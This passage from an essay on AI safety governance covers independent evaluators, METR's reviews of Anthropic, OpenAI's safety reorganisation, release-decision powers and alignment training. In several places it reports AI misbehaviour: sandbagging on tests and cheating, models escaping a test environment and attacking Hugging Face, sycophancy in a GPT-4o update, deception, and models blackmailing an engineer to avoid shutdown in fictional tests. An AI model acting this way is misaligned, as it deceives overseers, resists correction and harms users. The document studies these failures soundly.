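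An outsider depends on the builders most at this step, because only they can supply that version and they have usually spent months learning how to get good work out of the model. A lack of effort is also hardest to see here. Nobody at the company loses anything by accepting a low score on a weapons test, whereas a low score on a test that customers care about will send engineers to look for the fault. One practical check would be to ask whether the danger tests were run with tools and computing power as good as those used for the scores in the launch announcement.

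A capable model can sometimes recognise a test and underperform on purpose, and a tester who sees only its final answers is unlikely to notice. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the reasoning the model wrote out while working. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to reveal anything that would make the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, although METR had to take them largely on trust.

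### Interpreting the results and writing the report

An assessor interprets a result by comparing it with a threshold and deciding whether the difference is real. The model's builders can often explain an odd score, for instance by finding a broken tool that made the model fail, but they will look harder for such explanations when the score is alarming. An assessor can limit this bias by writing down, before testing starts, what result would count as crossing the threshold and which faults would justify a second run.

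In-house authors can put things in a risk report that no outsider would have known to ask about. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its misuse filters had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was pleased by how much alarming information the company had volunteered, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. Readers have to make the same assumption about any report written entirely by the people who built the model.

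The August report also shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true speedup was more than two times.

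METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public sentence may well have been literally true, but it gave readers a firmer and more reassuring impression than the private version did.

The consequences were limited. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. Unlike Anthropic, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An author who rounds in a reassuring direction does the most damage near that threshold, because the warning may then come too late to be useful. Nobody outside the company could have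 caught this from the published text. The person who checks the wording therefore needs to see the private numbers, and should not be someone who wants the model released.

### The Nimrod safety case

Before a company relies on a risk report, someone should try to prove it wrong. In 2006 Britain lost a military aircraft after a safety review in which an independent adviser was supposed to do this.

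On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades, and between 2001 and 2005 three organisations had worked on a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the Nimrod was safe enough to fly. A Ministry of Defence project team commissioned it, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

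Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer the government appointed to investigate, described in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) how all three failed. Because the Nimrod had flown for some thirty years, they assumed from the start that it was safe and treated the safety case as a way to document what everyone already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer at the handover meeting. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

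QinetiQ was a separate company that did not answer to BAE Systems. But Haddon-Cave found that it never settled its role, sent someone badly briefed to the handover meeting, and did not read BAE Systems' reports. It asked no searching questions, yet later endorsed the work. In the terms of the worked example, QinetiQ had almost no chance of seeing the problem, so its willingness to report hardly mattered. That willingness may also have been low, since Haddon-Cave thought QinetiQ too compliant and the Ministry team it advised wanted the job finished.

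The adviser's signature was arguably worse than having no adviser, because the Ministry team could point to an independent endorsement and had less reason to read the reports closely itself. An AI developer that sends a finished risk report to an outside reviewer a few days before launch is asking for a similar endorsement. Haddon-Cave's remedies included safety cases that were short, easy to understand and "home-grown", with the people who operate the aircraft taking part instead of leaving the work to consultants. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of trying to demonstrate safety.

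### METR inside Anthropic

METR was more involved in its work at Anthropic than QinetiQ was in its own work, and the terms changed over time. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read redacted and unredacted drafts, along with a critique by an internal Anthropic team that stress-tests claims like those in the report. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not have withstood a developer determined to game the review. In early 2026, METR reviewed two successive versions of another Anthropic report on sabotage, so its reviewers could see the report change during their review.

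Access still varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew its evidence only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review but did not, and it made no redactions and prompted only minor changes. Reviewers who see only the report can test its logic but have little means of checking its facts.

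The assessment that METR published on 5 November 2026 was much more thorough. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

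METR's main measure was a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable assumptions, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

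Most of the team judged, partly from private evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

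Access affected the finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged trend. That interpretation doesn't hold once the unreleased models are included. A fully independent evaluator without access would probably have honestly reported a milder result.

The public could check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and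 acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR could tell readers where it had relied on redacted evidence.

Anthropic also influenced the scope. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question and no longer could. Readers can see where a report has been redacted, but they would not have known about the dropped check if METR had not mentioned it.

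After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its policy. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

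Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has, and that its social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the team for the November assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

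Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August report and its redactions. That criticism counts against the idea that METR would only say what Anthropic wanted to hear, but it doesn't bear on the point about authority. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat risked not being rehired.

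Anthropic's newer terms deal with part of this. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff got company equipment and a place to work, but that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can no longer veto their conclusions. The arrangement places people with an outside employer inside the company, which is close to the independent assessor with full access in the worked example, although Anthropic still decides whether it continues.

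### OpenAI divides the work by subject

Most risk assessment happens inside the company, so its own reporting lines matter at least as much as its arrangements with outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded into the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving. He had run safety systems since 2024, and his work included tests for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain became interim head. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

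On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and had designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report the next day. A spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site, that the team still existed and that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

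The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The dispute is about whether a Preparedness team still exists in any meaningful sense. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

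There is a good case for giving each subject an owner. A biologist can tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, while a generalist may not know to ask. A specialist who stays with a subject from the first test to the finished safeguard can also tell the product team what to do about a bad result, which avoids the empty gun that Woods describes. Ownership also makes it clear who was responsible for a subject when something goes wrong.

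But some dangers span more than one subject. Weeks before the reported change, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This took hacking skill, which the cybersecurity lead would assess. But nobody had asked the models to do it, which has more to do with their tendencies than their knowledge of computers. Two subject leads could each reach a reasonable verdict on half of such a problem. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, AI agents with separate assignments often noticed a harm and treated it as someone else's responsibility.

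A single team also makes it easier to hold every subject to the same standard. If one lead rates a risk "high" on evidence that another would rate "moderate", the executives who decide on release cannot compare their ratings. Constantin complains that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does, since all the leads report to her as head of safety. That might work, but it depends on her having time to compare the evidence across subjects while running several other kinds of safety work, and on the leads telling her their doubts as well as their conclusions.

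Neither version of OpenAI's structure made the assessors independent of the people who train the models. The old Preparedness team judged the models' dangers and also designed the containment, so it was partly judging its own work. Since July, the safety teams have shared a vice-president with researchers whose success depends on more capable models. This gives testers closer contact with the people who know the model best, and it means that someone responsible for both groups settles their disputes. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra under this arrangement, so a bad result can still reach senior leaders. But that model's faults were serious and visible, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle an ambiguous result.

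### Why the author of OpenAI's launch reports resigned

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch reports, worked on the last part of this process. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he added that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable, and cited the attack on Hugging Face.

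David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and needed the rigour of nuclear power plants, The News International reported. He did not think one more rule would solve the problem. In an interview with NPR, he repeated that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. This does not contradict him, because a company can improve its guardrails after every failure and still rely on failures to find their weaknesses.

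If Robinson is right, changing a reporting line will not do much by itself. The person who writes the risk report starts work near the end of the process and has to work with every earlier compromise over threats, tests and time. Independence at that stage protects the report's wording but may protect little else.

### What the EU code requires of evaluators

The EU code is meant to protect those earlier stages by setting the conditions under which evaluators work, whether or not they are employed by the developer. Evaluators should get enough access to the model to do the job, including, where appropriate, access to its internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about its training and earlier test results, along with adequate computing power, staff and engineering support. Only the model's builders can provide these things,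 and the code makes it their duty to do so.

The code gives at least 20 working days, or about four weeks, as an example of adequate testing time for most risks and methods. That is well within the estimate of 110 days between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cited. But it would be hard to fit into OpenAI's schedule for September 2026, when one launch followed another within a couple of weeks, unless testing of each model began well before its predecessor came out.

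Signatories must also bring in qualified external evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The first exception leaves much to the developer's judgement, because deciding that a model is at least as safe is itself a risk assessment. A developer that relies on the second must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

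The EU code defines independent evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The demand for deep access makes operational independence difficult, because an evaluator who works in the developer's offices, on its computers and with its unreleased models depends on it every day, even if their salary is secure. The code also lets the developer choose the evaluator and control the fee. In Gujarat, false reports fell after researchers took both powers away from the factories.

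## Deciding whether a model may be released

Evaluators who are free to reach their own conclusions still depend on someone else to act on those conclusions. In the worked example, the independent assessor with full access found and reported 72% of problems in time. If executives acted on only half of those reports, the company would stop 36% of problems, fewer than it would stop with an embedded assessor and executives who acted on every report.

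Assessors judge how dangerous a model is, and executives weigh that danger against the benefits of releasing it. When one person does both, the decision about release tends to influence the assessment of danger. If different people make the two judgements and record them separately, executives have to be open about any risk they accept.

### Who decides at each developer

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards too weak and suggests stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

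The advisers have little protection from the people they advise. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. Leadership can also decide without them, since the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

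OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Peters reported for *The Verge* in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a launch over safety concerns. By then Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, chaired it. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the tests, so it learns about a model largely from people who may want to release it. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

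In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what could later undermine that reasoning. The framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides.

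Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer can veto a decision to proceed or only advise the chief executive.

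The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee Anthropic, usually get the report and the internal criticism only after the two executives have approved it. Outside reviewers, when the policy requires them, get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may also come too late to affect that approval. Anthropic hopes that in future the outside review will be finished before the board's. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide a warning.

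Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish less about who decides. Google DeepMind's framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability only after an internal governance body has found its safety case adequate, but does not specify which body. Meta leaves the judgement to unnamed senior decision-makers. xAI relies more on numerical limits, such as requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in a test. A numerical limit is harder to dispute in the week before a launch, but someone still has to choose the requests and decide what to do with a model that fails. METR found that xAI's policy had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, while Google DeepMind's and Meta's had both.

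The table shows the latest versions found for OpenAI and Anthropic. For the other developers, it shows the versions that were current when METR compared them in December 2025.

| Developer | Date of policy | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board |
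| Anthropic | July 2026 | In-house experts, with internal feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve in one special case |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified |
| Meta | February 2025 | Internal and external researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not specified |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified, though numerical limits apply | Not specified |

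Any launch team will be tempted to argue that one more model adds little risk because rivals have already released something as dangerous. As a special case, Anthropic requires the board and the trust to explicitly approve the risk report if this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards on similar grounds if it confirms what the rival did, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's rule is the better check on production pressure because it brings in people further from the competition when competition is the reason for the release.

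### Who can change the rules

A company can also get round a release policy by rewriting it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to revise the policy before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, and the launch followed in early September.

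OpenAI was therefore revising its rules for the most dangerous class of model while preparing to release the first one. It had good reason to, since it had written the old rules without such a model to study. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which only senior leaders could approve. But changes to the framework follow the same process as releases, in which the advisory group recommends and leadership decides, so the people who answer for the launch also control the standard it has to meet.

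Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This gives people outside management a say, but it does not stop the company from loosening its commitments. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, it no longer commits to meeting its full safety recommendations regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

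### Waivers on the space shuttle

The loss of *Columbia* shows how exceptions can accumulate when the people who grant them are also responsible for the schedule. In January 2003, foam from the shuttle's fuel tank damaged the heat protection on its left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return sixteen days later. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which there were pictures. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers had begun to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

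The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report blamed NASA's organisation of the shuttle programme as well as the foam that struck Columbia. Managers responsible for schedule and cost could also waive technical requirements. More than 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle were flying under waivers, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. After a large piece of foam came off during a launch in October 2002, managers let the next shuttle fly before the analysis of that loss was finished. They were trying to complete part of the International Space Station by a fixed date in February 2004.

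While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers wanted the military to take pictures of the wing. Managers looked for a firm requirement for the pictures, found none, and did not pursue them. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious, but could not get them without showing this first. The investigators observed that this reversed the usual burden of proof, under which engineers have to show that a flight is safe. They recommended a technical authority that would control the requirements and all waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

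An AI developer that releases a model despite a known risk is granting something like a waiver. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue, grants it or helps to grant it. A company can't wholly avoid combining these roles, because someone at the top has to be responsible for everything. But it can keep anyone below the top from both granting waivers and being responsible for revenue, and it can tell the board about each waiver before the launch.

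On paper, OpenAI mostly places the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. The advisory group recommends deployment when it is confident the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though OpenAI still regarded full safety cases as an aspiration. In practice, the burden can shift to a tester who has a doubt but no measurement to support it.

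### OpenAI's flattering update

This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, days after it published the framework. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. It could also reinforce their doubts, stoke their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and on 2 May published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

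The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

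User approval was a poor guide to this fault because people often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model might have scored better. The expert testers were the only people in the process who had noticed anything wrong, and they were in much the same position as the shuttle engineers.

Under the new framework, OpenAI had little reason to send the update to its Safety Advisory Group. The framework covers models that could plausibly reach dangerous levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and making a model's personality more ingratiating does not bring it closer to those levels. A company can have a careful release process for catastrophic risks and a much weaker one for ordinary updates that reach a very large number of people.

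OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user ratings were good. It also planned to let some users volunteer for early testing.

OpenAI has since cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly over deception, a fault that internal tests had revealed, so it is still unclear what the company would do if the numbers looked good but a few experienced testers were uneasy. OpenAI has also added harmful manipulation to the risks it assesses. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

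A developer could act on a tester's unease by delaying the launch for a few days while someone tries to turn the doubt into a test. OpenAI could have asked the GPT-4o testers for examples, built a small set of similar conversations, and compared the new version with the old one on those conversations. A company that has already announced a launch date may not think it has time to do this.

### When testing outlasts the schedule

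Suppose a new model needs 15 working days of testing, but the company has announced its launch for day 12. It can cut the tests, release the model to a limited group on day 12 while testing continues, or move the launch to day 15.

How much a developer loses by cutting tests depends on which ones it cuts. If testers make 20 attempts a day at one dangerous task and the model always fails, they will have 240 failures after 12 days and 300 after 15. By the reasoning used earlier for shorter tests, the model's true success rate could still be about 1.2% after 12 days and 1.0% after 15, so the extra days add little. But testers may need those last three days to investigate a strange result or retest the model after a repair, which could be the most useful part of the work.

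These figures are invented to compare the three choices. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the last three days would reveal a fault, which the company would then fix. Releasing the faulty model to everyone would cause $200 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. Each day of delay costs $2 million. Releasing the model to a tenth of customers halves the cost of delay.

| Choice | Cost of delay | Total expected cost if harm grows with the number of users | Total expected cost if one user can cause all the harm |
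|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tests and release to everyone | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Release to a tenth of customers | $3 million | $4 million | $13 million |
| Move the launch to day 15 | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

A limited release is the least harmful choice for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which does more damage the more people use the model. It is the most harmful choice if a single session could do all the damage, for example because the model might break into other computers on its own. It is also a poor choice if the company intends to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the company cannot recall copies that early users have downloaded.

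Product leaders should not be able to shorten testing, because they may not know what the lost days would have shown and they benefit if nobody finds out. The head of risk assessment should decide whether a shorter test programme is good enough and record what it leaves out. The executive who signs the release can limit it to a smaller group of users, but only if the head of risk assessment agrees in writing that this would reduce the harm. OpenAI's framework already counts restricting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so a limited release need not be improvised.

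Anyone responsible for the launch should be free to postpone it. The head of assessment should also be able to postpone it for as long as the agreed tests require, because a product leader has an incentive not to wait. The product team will certainly bear the $6 million cost of delay, but the $10 million is only an expected cost, and much of it may fall on people outside the company.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days later than its policy allowed, and that the extra time had produced better tests. It then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). However, a model can gain more ability during a longer interval before anyone tests it again. For a launch, the company could wait to announce a date until the agreed tests are finished.

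### Advice, written reasons and vetoes

If assessors can only advise, decisions are quick and one executive is clearly responsible for them. But the executive can overrule good advice and leave little record of it. OpenAI reduces this problem by recording the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. It also publishes its reasons for major deployments. But its framework does not expressly require leadership to answer the group's objections or tell the public that the group objected.

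A duty to give written reasons would close that gap. An executive who wanted to release a model against advice would first have to identify the finding they rejected, explain why, and send the explanation to the board. Writing it would take little time for an executive with a good reason, but would be awkward for one whose only reason was the launch date. Incident reviewers could also compare the explanation with what happened later. The duty would restrain executives only if someone who can stop the launch reads the explanation beforehand.

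A veto works even if an executive is determined to go ahead, but assessors who know that a "fail" will stop the launch may be more reluctant to give one, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Executives will also take more interest in who holds the veto. If OpenAI gave its current advisory group a veto, leadership would still appoint the members and could replace them when their terms ended. By the IIA's reasoning, someone who can veto a release is part of management and should not later audit the decision.

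A temporary hold avoids some of these problems. For example, the head of assessment could stop a launch for ten working days, after which the board would decide. Like the carrier sailor who can abort a landing, the head of assessment could stop a launch but not approve one. The hold gives the board time to hear from the assessors directly, and a false alarm does less harm than it would under a permanent veto.

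The choice among these powers should depend mainly on whether the company can undo a mistake. Written reasons may be enough for an ordinary update, which the company can withdraw within days, as OpenAI did with one to GPT-4o. A model past a severe risk threshold, or one whose weights the company plans to publish, justifies at least a hold, and the launch should then go ahead only if the board agrees.

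Recent decisions to stop are weak evidence of how well these powers work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This shows that a chief executive can put safety ahead of a launch, but it does not test the case where a check on the chief executive matters, which is when the chief executive wants to release a model and the assessors do not.

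*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for outside pressure on these decisions, through legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. Anthropic's policy goes further in principle and suggests that third parties should eventually determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would take the final judgement away from everyone with a stake in the launch, but until such a body exists, the company has to decide for itself.

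### Keeping product leaders responsible

Product leaders may take less care if they know a separate gatekeeper will check a model, as may have happened with the Nimrod project team and with banks that hired risk officers. This is a good reason not to let the gatekeeper write the case for release. NASA's later rules divide responsibility better. A programme manager remains responsible for the programme's safety, but needs the agreement of a technical authority outside the programme's chain of command to accept a significant safety risk.

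An AI developer could require the product leader to sign a statement that the model is safe enough to release, list the remaining risks and answer for them if something goes wrong. The gatekeeper would sign to confirm only that the evidence supports the statement. If the gatekeeper returned a weak case, the product team's release would be delayed, giving the team a reason to do the work properly at the start.

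That incentive disappears if the gatekeeper quietly repairs every weak case. Yet Woods's safety group also needs to offer practical help, or managers will stop listening to it. The company can meet both needs by placing safety engineers in the product team to help build the case, and giving the final check to someone who did not work on the case. The embedded engineers can suggest a different safeguard while there is still time to build it. The gatekeeper can then reject the result without criticising his or her own work.

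Some product teams will still learn to satisfy the gatekeeper instead of looking for dangers themselves. The company could watch for this by tracking how many serious faults the gatekeeper finds that the team missed. A rising number might mean that the team has become careless or that the gatekeeper has become better at finding faults, so someone would need to examine the individual cases.

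## Training models to behave as intended

Training models to behave as intended has the strongest case for embedding of any safety work, although one part of it has to stay separate. A gatekeeper can send back a model that deceives its users, but the people who train the model have to fix it, often while other teams are using the same training run to make it better at coding or research.

### How alignment training works

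A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. It picks up many ways of behaving, including those of the rogue machines in science fiction. Alignment training tries to make one of them, that of a helpful and honest assistant, the normal one. (Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the text beforehand, which is a misuse safeguard.)

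The work usually starts from written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Researchers then have to turn these principles into training, because publishing them is not enough to make a model follow them.

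One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the rewards often come from a second model trained on judgements about which of two answers is better. If this second model scores flattering answers too highly, the main model will learn to flatter.

The order of these steps matters too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads artificial documents that discuss its principles. Two models given the same fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had described. A safety team that received the model only at the end of training could not use this method.

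### Why the researchers need to be inside

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down when placed in fictional dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company traced the cause and changed its training.

The researchers considered three explanations. The alignment training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the alignment training might not have covered situations like these. To test these, they retrained copies of the models on different data and followed several versions through reinforcement learning. The third explanation was largely right. Nearly all the alignment examples were ordinary chats, while people were starting to use Claude as an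 agent that operates tools by itself. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the old chat exercises produced a small but significant improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

An outsider would have struggled to work this out, because it took knowledge of the training data, access to the model at earlier stages, and enough computing power to retrain it many times. The knowledge also goes out of date, because the teams that teach a model new skills keep changing and expanding their part of the training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that alignment data that worked for one model may not be enough for the next. Someone who attends the training team's meetings will hear about such a change when it happens, much as the pharmacist on the ward heard about a prescription while the doctor was still deciding.

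Alignment researchers also need a say in the final model. Anthropic adds a promising fix to a large training run, and the researchers watch for side effects as well as the expected improvement. Anthropic has applied the new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. A separate department that made the same discovery would have had to persuade the training team to change a very expensive run, perhaps shortly before a launch.

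Incentives are less of a problem here than in risk assessment. Customers also want an agent that asks before it deletes their files, so the product team and the alignment researchers want the same thing much of the time. Their goals differ on behaviour that pleases customers but harms them, such as flattery, and on faults that no customer will notice for years.

### Research that the next release does not need

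Faults of the second kind are the reason to protect some researchers from the release schedule. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. If that is right, a team that only repairs the next model's faults will do useful work but may still be unprepared for the problems that matter most. Research on those problems has no customer, and a manager can postpone it at every launch without any visible loss.

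OpenAI tried to protect research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to solve the problem within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

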